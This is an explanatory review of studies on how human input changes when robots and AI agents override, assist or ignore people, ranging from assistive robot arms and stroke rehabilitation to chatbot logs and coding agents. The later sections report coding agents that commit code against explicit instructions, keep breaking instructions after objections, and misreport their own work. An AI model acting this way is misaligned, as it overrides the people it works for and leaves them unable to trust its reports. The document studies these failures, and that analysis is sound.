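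A robot rewarded only for picking up the better bottle would ignore the joystick, since the user can't physically stop it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore gave it 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and took away 0.32 points for each step on which it was clearly heading for a bottle the user didn't want. When its aim is obvious, a user with *A* = 0.5 switches after two steps on average. Insisting then costs 0.64 points and gains 1. A user with *A* = 0.25 takes four steps, which costs 1.28 points, so the robot does better to give way. (This leaves out discounting and the length of the path.)

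In the experiment, 51 people each cleared the table three times. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. When the robot followed people's preferences, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles. When it used the model, 12 of 16 switched to the robot's bottle in at least one trial, and 9 did so in the last trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. With the remaining 18 people, the robot went to its own bottle whatever they did.

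People who worked with the adaptive robot rated their trust in it at 3.94 out of 5 on average. This was significantly higher than the rating from people whom the robot ignored (*p* = 0.010), and not significantly different from the rating when it followed people's preferences. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers warned the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", but describe no such warning for the group it ignored, so surprise may explain some of that group's distrust. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and similar trust when people carried objects with a robot or had to get past one.

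Switching bottles did not make people's input less frequent, but it changed what the input showed. After a user switches, a push to the right shows that they accept the right bottle, not that they would have chosen it themselves. A system that learned preferences from the last trial would infer that 9 of the 16 people preferred the robot's bottle, although all 16 had originally picked the other. Its data would appear to support the robot's choice more strongly as the robot insisted more. People may give way less readily over something they care about more than the order of two bottles.

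The people the robot ignored are the closest match to a constantly overridden pilot, but the results for them show only where the arm went, which they couldn't influence. Some may have kept pushing the joystick towards their own bottle until the end, and others may have let go.

### Patients who let the robot do the lifting

Researchers in rehabilitation robotics use the term "slacking" for people doing less because a machine is helping. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. A robot can support a stroke patient's weak arm during exercises, but patients need to work at the movement themselves to recover, so engineers in this field have measured people's effort directly.

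*Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 14 people whose left arm was weak after a stroke. Each wore a robotic exoskeleton on that arm and moved a green dot on a screen to follow a red one from side to side for two minutes. In some runs they also had to click a mouse with the other hand whenever certain symbols appeared. The researchers estimated each patient's effort by comparing the force the robot supplied with the force it supplied when the patient relaxed completely.

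Without the distraction, patients carried about half the weight of their arm and the robot carried the rest. With it, the robot carried about another quarter, so the patients' effort halved, and their vertical error doubled. The researchers added a beep that repeated faster as the error grew. Effort and accuracy returned almost to their levels without the distraction, and patients still responded correctly to the symbols about as often (63% of the time, compared with 65% without the beep). The beep also increased effort when there was no distraction.

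The drop in effort was smaller in 14 people without a stroke and in five stroke patients who used their stronger arm. The robot helped in every run, so the study can't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of help on what patients did. The robot also didn't override them. But the study shows that people can quickly supply more input when they get a signal that it is needed.

The force patients used became a worse guide to what they could do. A therapist who took a quarter of the arm's weight as a patient's limit would be wrong, because the same patient could lift about twice as much on hearing the beep. Patients' input remained almost as good a guide to where they wanted to move. The target moved from side to side, and in that direction neither their error nor the robot's assistance increased significantly. Like the drone pilots who left the landing to the copilot, patients mainly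 did less of what the machine could do for them.

A robot can make slacking worse if it uses the patient's errors to learn how much help to give. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes an adaptive controller that stroke patients allowed to do most of the lifting. Its engineers added a "forgetting" term, which makes the robot reduce its force whenever the error is small. Patients then did more of the work, and their error rose only slightly. Secoli and colleagues used a controller of this kind.

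A small invented model shows why forgetting matters. Let the arm weigh 1 unit, with the patient lifting *H* and the machine lifting *M*. The error is the weight that neither carries, *E* = 1 − *H* − *M*. Both lift more when there is an error and ease off otherwise:

next *H* = 0.9*H* + 0.5*E*

next *M* = 0.95*M* + 0.25*E*

The patient and the machine settle at *H* = *M* = 5*E*, so each carries about 45% of the weight and the error is about 9%. If the machine never eases off, its rule becomes next *M* = *M* + 0.25*E*, and it keeps adding force until the error is zero. But with no error, the patient's lift shrinks by a tenth at every step. The only stable result is *M* = 1 and *H* = 0, where the machine carries all the weight with no error and the patient makes no effort.

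The modern version of this idea is "assist-as-needed" control, in which the robot leaves patients in control while they can move on their own and helps only when their performance falls below an acceptable level (*Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*). Such systems usually adjust the help from one trial to the next, according to *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons*. The lander copilot, by contrast, doesn't gradually withdraw help to see whether the pilot could do more.

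Not everyone slacks when a robot helps them. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients needed no more help by the end of five assisted trials than at the start. In *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, nine long-term stroke survivors trained for ten sessions, and only the few least impaired showed a significant slacking effect. Slacking may hinder recovery when it does occur. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more recovered less movement. This is a correlation, and patients who were recovering poorly for other reasons may also have tried less hard.

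### Grades that depend on what the learner did before

People who don't steer a robot can still grade its actions. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) show in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a grade depends on how the learner has been behaving, as well as on the action and what the person wants. Designers often assume that it depends only on the last two.

Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

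The dog didn't actually learn. For two rounds it behaved as the researchers had described, and in the third it always took the roundabout route. Everyone therefore graded the same first step in the third round:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average grade | Median grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the bad dog for taking the roundabout route, which was an improvement for that dog. They gave the other two dogs significantly lower grades, which did not differ significantly from each other.

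MacGlashan and colleagues compare such grades to the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the average of the action values in situation *s*, weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout route 5 and the shortest permitted route 10. While the dog always crosses the green squares, *V* is 0 and the roundabout route has an advantage of +5. Once the dog always takes the shortest permitted route, *V* rises to 10 and the roundabout route's advantage falls to −5. The shortest permitted route is still the best, but its advantage is now 0 because *V* equals the value of the route the dog always takes.

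A program that treats these grades as a fixed reward will learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose it averages all the grades for each route. The shortest route earns +10 at first, but the trainer's praise fades as the dog gets used to taking it, and the average sinks towards 0. The roundabout route, which the dog tried only early on, keeps its average of +5, so the program eventually goes back to it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this unlearning, and report that it can happen with TAMER, an earlier method that learns a fixed score for each action from people's grades. Treating grades as rewards can also lead a program to repeat a loop of actions for the praise, such as leaving the path and returning to it.

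Their own method, COACH, uses each grade to adjust the policy directly:

θ ← θ + η *f* ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, η is a small step size and *f* is the grade. The term ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the change in θ that most increases the probability of the action the learner has just taken. Dividing by that probability, π(*s*, *a*), prevents common actions from gaining an edge merely because the learner takes them, and gets grades for them, more often. A positive grade makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A grade of zero changes nothing, so the learner keeps what it knows when the trainer stops praising it. If the grades equal the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

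People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the method applies each grade to an action from a few steps earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) notes that the original robot experiments used a delay of 0.2 seconds, but found that just over one second suited its own task and trainers.

The advantage function doesn't fully explain the dog experiment. The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so its step should have earned a grade of about zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average, perhaps to punish it for not improving. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can perform poorly even when the grades follow the advantage function. It also proves that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with three different ways of grading.

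A system can learn from these grades if it takes its own recent behaviour into account. But the trainer also has to know how the dog has been behaving, and can find out only by watching. If a safety program corrected the dog's steps before the trainer saw them, the trainer would overestimate how well the dog had been walking and judge each new step against that estimate. A lander player who reports whether the craft landed between the flags uses a fixed standard, so that grade should depend less on earlier flights.

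People may also grade a robot less often when they have to steer it at the same time. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) had 13 people train a simulated humanoid robot. The robot's right arm bent and straightened in a set pattern, and a learning program had to make the left arm match. People tensed their forearm whenever the right arm bent, and a sensor band sent the muscle signal to the program. With the other hand, they pressed keys to reward or punish what the left arm did. Each person tried giving the muscle signal alone, grading alone, and doing both.

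Grades looked sparser when people did both, but the total number did not differ significantly. Neither did the accuracy of the muscle signal or the robot's final performance. People mostly graded the robot when its arm was still. When the right arm moved, they concentrated on their own muscles, so the program got few grades for how it moved between positions. The program also received an automatic reward at every step, which could have made up for missing grades. The study therefore gives weak evidence that input became rarer, and no good evidence that the remaining grades were worse.

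### Correcting a robot that keeps failing

People who have given up on correcting a robot are hard to distinguish from people who are satisfied with it, because both do nothing. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could better distinguish the two because they had decided in advance which of a robot's movements would fail. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. Each person supervised 64 trials. The robot was set to succeed without correction in 75% of trials for half the participants and in only 25% for the other half.

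The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact it learned nothing, and everyone received full pay. The arm yielded to each push, then headed for the nearest hole, so corrections worked immediately but had no lasting effect.

| | Incompetent robot (25% success) | Competent robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
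| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they assumed people would distrust the incompetent robot and correct it too much. People also corrected the competent robot earlier. When the arm took a direct path, they stepped in with about 14% of the path left for the competent robot and 5% for the incompetent one.

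The timing of the missed corrections suggests that people were not giving up. They missed more in the first half of the session than in the second, whereas people who were giving up should miss more as time goes on. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. People who wait until the last 5% of the path will sometimes correct the robot too late. The workload may also have contributed, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections per person and the competent one only 16. People still made almost nine out of ten of the necessary corrections to the incompetent robot, even though it never improved.

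These missed corrections would mislead the many learning systems that treat the absence of a correction as approval. People left uncorrected about 5 of the incompetent robot's 48 failures and nearly all of its 16 successes, so about a quarter of the uncorrected trials were failures. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% and 7.1%, respectively, and advise designers to trust a lack of correction less when the robot is competent. Those figures don't fit their other results, which support the opposite advice.

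The study also varied how easily people could tell where the arm was going. "Legible" movement exaggerates the start of a path so that an observer can quickly see the goal, while "illegible" movement starts towards the wrong goal. Neither made a significant difference to how many corrections people missed or made needlessly, though with ten people in each group the study could have missed a modest effect. Harder pushes tended to be slightly more precise. This link was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly than when it took a direct path, so a system shouldn't be designed to treat every forceful correction as accurate.

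### Showing people what the robot has learned

People who think a robot is learning may work harder to teach it, even when it learns nothing from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classified 20 studies by how often the robot updated what it had learned and by what the teacher could see of this. In some studies, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze or scripted responses made it look attentive. Teachers in these studies exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to suit the robot.

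This extra effort goes against the idea that ignoring people makes them stop trying. Whether it would help a real learner depends on how the learner uses the input. Exaggerated movements can make a person's goal easier to recognise, but like drivers' overcorrections, they would mislead a program that copies people's movements.

People also waste effort when they can't see what a robot has already learned. In one study that Dallas and colleagues discuss, people who gave all their demonstrations before the program learned anything repeated themselves more than people teaching a program that learned along the way and asked for examples, so much of their input added nothing new. In another study, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations without learning anything, yet people gave it more varied examples and it performed better after training. Apparently a visible change in the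 robot can improve teaching even when the robot hasn't learned anything. Dallas and colleagues took their 20 studies from a single reference list and ran no experiment of their own, so they can't say how common these effects are.

A small experiment by Habibian and colleagues tested whether showing people what a robot has learned improves their corrections. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a wooden chair, and could stop it at any time and move it to the right place. Each person worked with three versions of the system:

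- In the plain version, people could only watch how the robot moved.
- In the screen version, a monitor also showed the points the robot planned to reach, in green if it was confident and in red if it was unsure.
- In the headset version, people saw the points overlaid on the real workspace, and a wristband squeezed them when the arm approached a point it was unsure about.

With the plain version, people misread which leg the robot was reaching for in 35% of trials and taught it about a different one. This never happened with the screen or the headset. After the corrections, the robot placed the legs more accurately with the screen than with the plain version (*p* < 0.05), and more accurately still with the headset (*p* < 0.001).

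Without a display, people's corrections were less informative, although they may have been just as frequent and careful. If the arm is reaching for the left leg and someone moves it to the right one, the program records the right leg as the correct choice for that moment. The person saw and felt the arm move, so they had feedback on the outcome of their own action, but they couldn't see the plan they were correcting.

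The result fits the earlier joystick study in which people gave clearer input when they could see the robot's guess about their goal. It seems at odds with Wang and colleagues' finding that legible movement made no significant difference, but a marker on the target needs much less interpretation than the shape of a path. Habibian and colleagues always displayed the robot's plan together with its confidence, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. Their robot also accepted every correction, so the study doesn't show that a display would restore the input of someone a copilot keeps overriding.

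Researchers could test this with a lander copilot that marks its estimate of where the player wants to land. Unlike a mark for every override, this mark would change slowly enough to follow, and a player who saw it in the wrong place would know that the estimate was wrong and the copilot needed a clear signal. The display would have to be on or near the craft's path, because a lander player has little time to look away. Some of the people teaching the chair robot complained that the monitor made them take their eyes off the arm.

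## Chatbot and coding-agent users whose corrections are not followed

A developer asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own, to fix a bug but not to commit the change (save it in the project's permanent history) until she has checked it. The agent commits the fix anyway. She repeats the instruction, and the agent commits the next fix too. Like the lander player, she asked for one thing and got another, but she asked in words. Being ignored needn't make her any worse at saying what she wants, though it may make her stop saying it.

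No published experiment seems to have varied how often an assistant ignores people and then measured the quality of what they say next. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026) varied how an assistant guided developers. Developers wrote an average of 3.1 prompts per conversation with the ordinary version, and 3.6 and 3.3 with two others. An assistant's behaviour can change how many prompts people write, but none of these versions ignored people on purpose.

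In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded coding sessions with two agents, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. A language model played the user, based on what the real person had wanted. The agent that avoided those actions did better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The simulated users followed a programmed rule for when to give up on a request, so the study can't show when real people give up or how their messages change before they do.

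### What people do after a bad answer

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the opening request, about 55% of messages asked for something new and 36% tried again with a correction or more detail. Another 6.5% repeated the same prompt, and fewer than 2% expressed praise or satisfaction. The retries with new information averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests. Being shorter doesn't make them worse input, since "use metres" can be a complete correction when the rest of the request is already in the conversation.

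Messages late in a conversation are mostly corrections. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the 34 from WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards reacted to the previous answer, almost always because something was wrong or missing. These messages exclude people who had already given up, so they don't show that people persist when an assistant ignores them. In 74 conversations from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots, only 32 users sent a third message. The log doesn't show whether the other 42 had what they wanted.

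Assistants often fail to act on corrections. Liu and colleagues compared answers from before and after a user's complaint, using a scoring program that took the complaint into account. The later answer scored higher in only 58% of the LMSYS cases and 74% of the WildChat cases. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that models failed to comply with 65 of 129 messages clarifying a requirement and 29 of 41 messages questioning an answer.

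Some people leave without complaining. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected conversations along with users' notes on how they went, describes one person who gave up on a coding problem because more troubleshooting seemed like too much effort. Another became frustrated and went back to simple tasks they knew ChatGPT could do. In a log of those tasks, that person would look satisfied. A third sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about a tenth of what the assistant said was wrong, which nothing in the conversation itself showed.

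Starting a new conversation can also hide a failure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises people to do this, and to repeat the same information, when the current conversation is going badly. The old conversation then ends without a complaint. The new one may include all the corrections in its first request, so the assistant appears to have got the task right first time.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of coding agents, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and some agents kept doing so after repeated objections. For about 91% of the episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem. In the 1,504 that the log shows were solved, the agent usually fixed the problem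 after the developer objected, but in 5.5% the developer said they had done the work themselves. Tang and colleagues think the real share is higher, because developers can undo or repair code without telling the agent.

### How silence becomes approval

Suppose the developer in the opening example objects to the first two early commits, then stops mentioning them. She checks each change after the agent has committed it, which is a nuisance but quicker than arguing. The agent makes eight more early commits, and each time she simply sends the next task. A careless training process might use the log as follows:

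1. A program pairs each of the agent's turns with the developer's next message.
2. A language model labels the turn −1 if that message contains a complaint and +1 if it doesn't.
3. Training makes the turns labelled +1 more likely and those labelled −1 less likely.

The ten early commits receive two labels of −1 and eight of +1, a total of +6. If every label counts equally, training makes the agent more likely to commit early, although the developer never wanted it to. If more users then stopped objecting, the next logs would appear to support early commits even more.

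Labelling errors can also cause open complaints to be recorded as silence. When Liu and colleagues had a language model look for users' reactions in the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of them, even with an improved prompt. The process above would count every complaint the model missed as approval.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues trained a model this way, so the example describes a mistake designers could make, not one these studies document. Readers could make a similar mistake when interpreting statistics. Tang and colleagues found that failures per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. They counted only failures that developers objected to, so the decline could mean that agents improved, developers objected less, or both.

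### Treating silence as missing data

How much silence reveals depends on how often people object when something is wrong. Let *b* be the share of turns in which the agent breaks an instruction, and *c* the probability that the user objects to such a turn. If people never object to a good turn, the share of quiet turns that contain a broken instruction is

*b*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *bc*)

With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9, this comes to 2.4%, so silence is a fairly safe sign of approval. If users become discouraged and *c* falls to 0.3, it rises to 14.9%. The log alone isn't enough to detect this change, because users would then object to 6% of turns. They would object just as often if the agent broke only 6.7% of instructions and they objected to 90% of those failures.

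A safer method would mark a turn as missing data if the agent repeats something the user has objected to and the user says nothing. Training would then give the turn no weight:

| How training treats the eight quiet commits | Total for all ten | Effect on early commits |
|---|---|---|
| As approval | +6 | More likely |
| As missing data | −2 | Less likely |
| As breaches of an instruction still in force | −10 | Much less likely |

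The treatment in the last row doesn't need the developer to react, because a program can compare each commit with her original instruction. But the treatment would be wrong if she had changed her mind and no longer cared when the agent commits, much as some people in the bottle experiment came to accept the robot's choice. When the log doesn't show whether she changed her mind, it is more cautious to label the turn as missing data. Marking every quiet turn as missing would go too far, because the remaining data would be almost all complaints, with few examples of good work.

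For each thing the user wanted, Kim and colleagues' simulator records whether the agent has met the user's criteria, whether the user dropped the request because it no longer applied, and whether they abandoned it because the agent was making no progress. A training program could use similar records to exclude abandoned requests from its examples of success. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) likewise uses separate labels for conversations that end because the user's goal is met and for failures such as forgetting an instruction or doing something unrequested.

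Statisticians can also correct for missing answers by giving more weight to the ones they have. If users object to 30% of broken instructions, each objection would count about 3.3 times (1/0.3). This requires an estimate of the objection rate, *c*, from outside the conversation, perhaps from asking a random sample of users whether the agent followed their instructions. Weighting can't recover anything from people who have stopped objecting, because they supply no objections to weight.

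Whether people keep or delete an agent's code is another source of evidence. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) linked almost 18,000 coding sessions to the code that developers committed. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into those commits, and people deleted 29.8%. Some deletions are rejections that the developer never put into words, but others may just remove code that was no longer needed.

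Baumann and colleagues also calculated how much unrecorded failures could lower the average success score. A language model had scored the sessions, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. If people had abandoned another 10% of all sessions without leaving a record, and each of these scored zero, the average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

### Training on the corrections people do make

Jin and colleagues avoid treating silence as approval by learning from the corrections themselves. When a user asks for changes, a model rewrites its answer accordingly. Training then favours the rewrite, *y*⁺, over the original, *y*⁻, by reducing

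−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The sum shrinks as the rewrite becomes more likely relative to the original. A turn without a correction produces no pair, so silence counts neither for nor against the answer.

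For requests without corrections, a second method generates 64 new answers and has a scoring program rank them using a summary of the user's past preferences. The model is then trained to favour the highest-ranked answer over the lowest. The ranking is a guess at the user's missing reaction, and its accuracy depends on the summary. If the developer had stopped mentioning early commits long ago, a summary of her recent messages might leave out that she minds them.

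On conversations kept out of training, a judging program preferred the small starting model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after training on answers rewritten using the users' corrections, and to 46.3% after training on answers rewritten without them. The corrections therefore contained useful information, but many were poor. Without a filter to remove low-quality examples, the gain in a related comparison was 2.5 percentage points instead of 23.4.

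Liu and colleagues had more mixed results. They trained the model Vicuna on new answers to WildChat requests where users had complained about the original answer. Vicuna scored 6.86 on a test of 80 short questions when the new answers took the complaints into account, compared with 6.38 when they didn't. But on a test of longer, more complex questions, taking the complaints into account lowered its score from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 it scored before training. They suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

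Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results are partly due to the judging programs. They inserted errors into good answers and asked models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. With 1,000 comments from real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

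They then looked at cases in which only the answer written with the comment had fixed the problem. In the real conversations, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are approximate because human checkers often disagreed with the program used to determine whether a problem in a real conversation had been fixed. For the inserted errors, where the checkers and the program agreed well, the judge still chose wrongly in 45% of the large model's cases. A filter with the same weakness could throw away corrections that a model can't work out for itself.

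None of these studies compared corrections from users the assistant had been ignoring with corrections from users it had obeyed. Nobody therefore knows how much of the noise in the logs, if any, comes from discouraged users.

### Interrupting and approving coding agents

Users of coding agents often object. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3%. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so they may be unusually engaged. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it had changed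 more than they asked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reported by Blockchain News, found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. This suggests that people don't gradually give up on correcting agents, which would lead experienced users to interrupt less. Experienced users also approved fewer actions one by one, letting the agent run without asking for permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

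The two changes may be connected. A user who stops approving each action can no longer refuse a bad one before it happens, and has to interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the product to suit them. The comparison also leaves out anyone who quit early, including because the agent ignored them. It shows that users who stay don't generally fall silent, but it doesn't measure whether their interruptions are clear or whether the agent obeys them.

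Approvals can become less informative even when their number stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop looking closely at them. This happens because people are asked too often, not because they are overridden. In a hypothetical example, an attentive user approves 99% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by about 5. If a tired user approves 99% of good actions and 90% of bad ones, an approval multiplies those odds by only 1.1.

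### Where the comparison with steering fails

Unlike a pilot, a chatbot user has time to compare the answer with the request and see that the assistant did something else. They can also ask why, though the models in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* handled such challenges badly. Written corrections also don't depend on a feel for the controls, so "Don't commit until I've checked" is as clear the tenth time as the first. The logs give more reason to worry about corrections that chatbot users never send than about corrections that have become harder to understand.

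Long agent runs weaken this contrast. The sessions in *SWE-chat* contain about nine agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command, for every user message. Most turns with Claude Code took less than a minute and a half, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. A developer who returns after such a run may see only the agent's summary, which may be wrong. In 22.6% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied, the agent had misreported its own work, and in more than a quarter of those it had also broken an explicit instruction. The developer noticed the problem in these cases. When nobody notices, the override stays hidden, and the developer's next message may build on work the agent never did.
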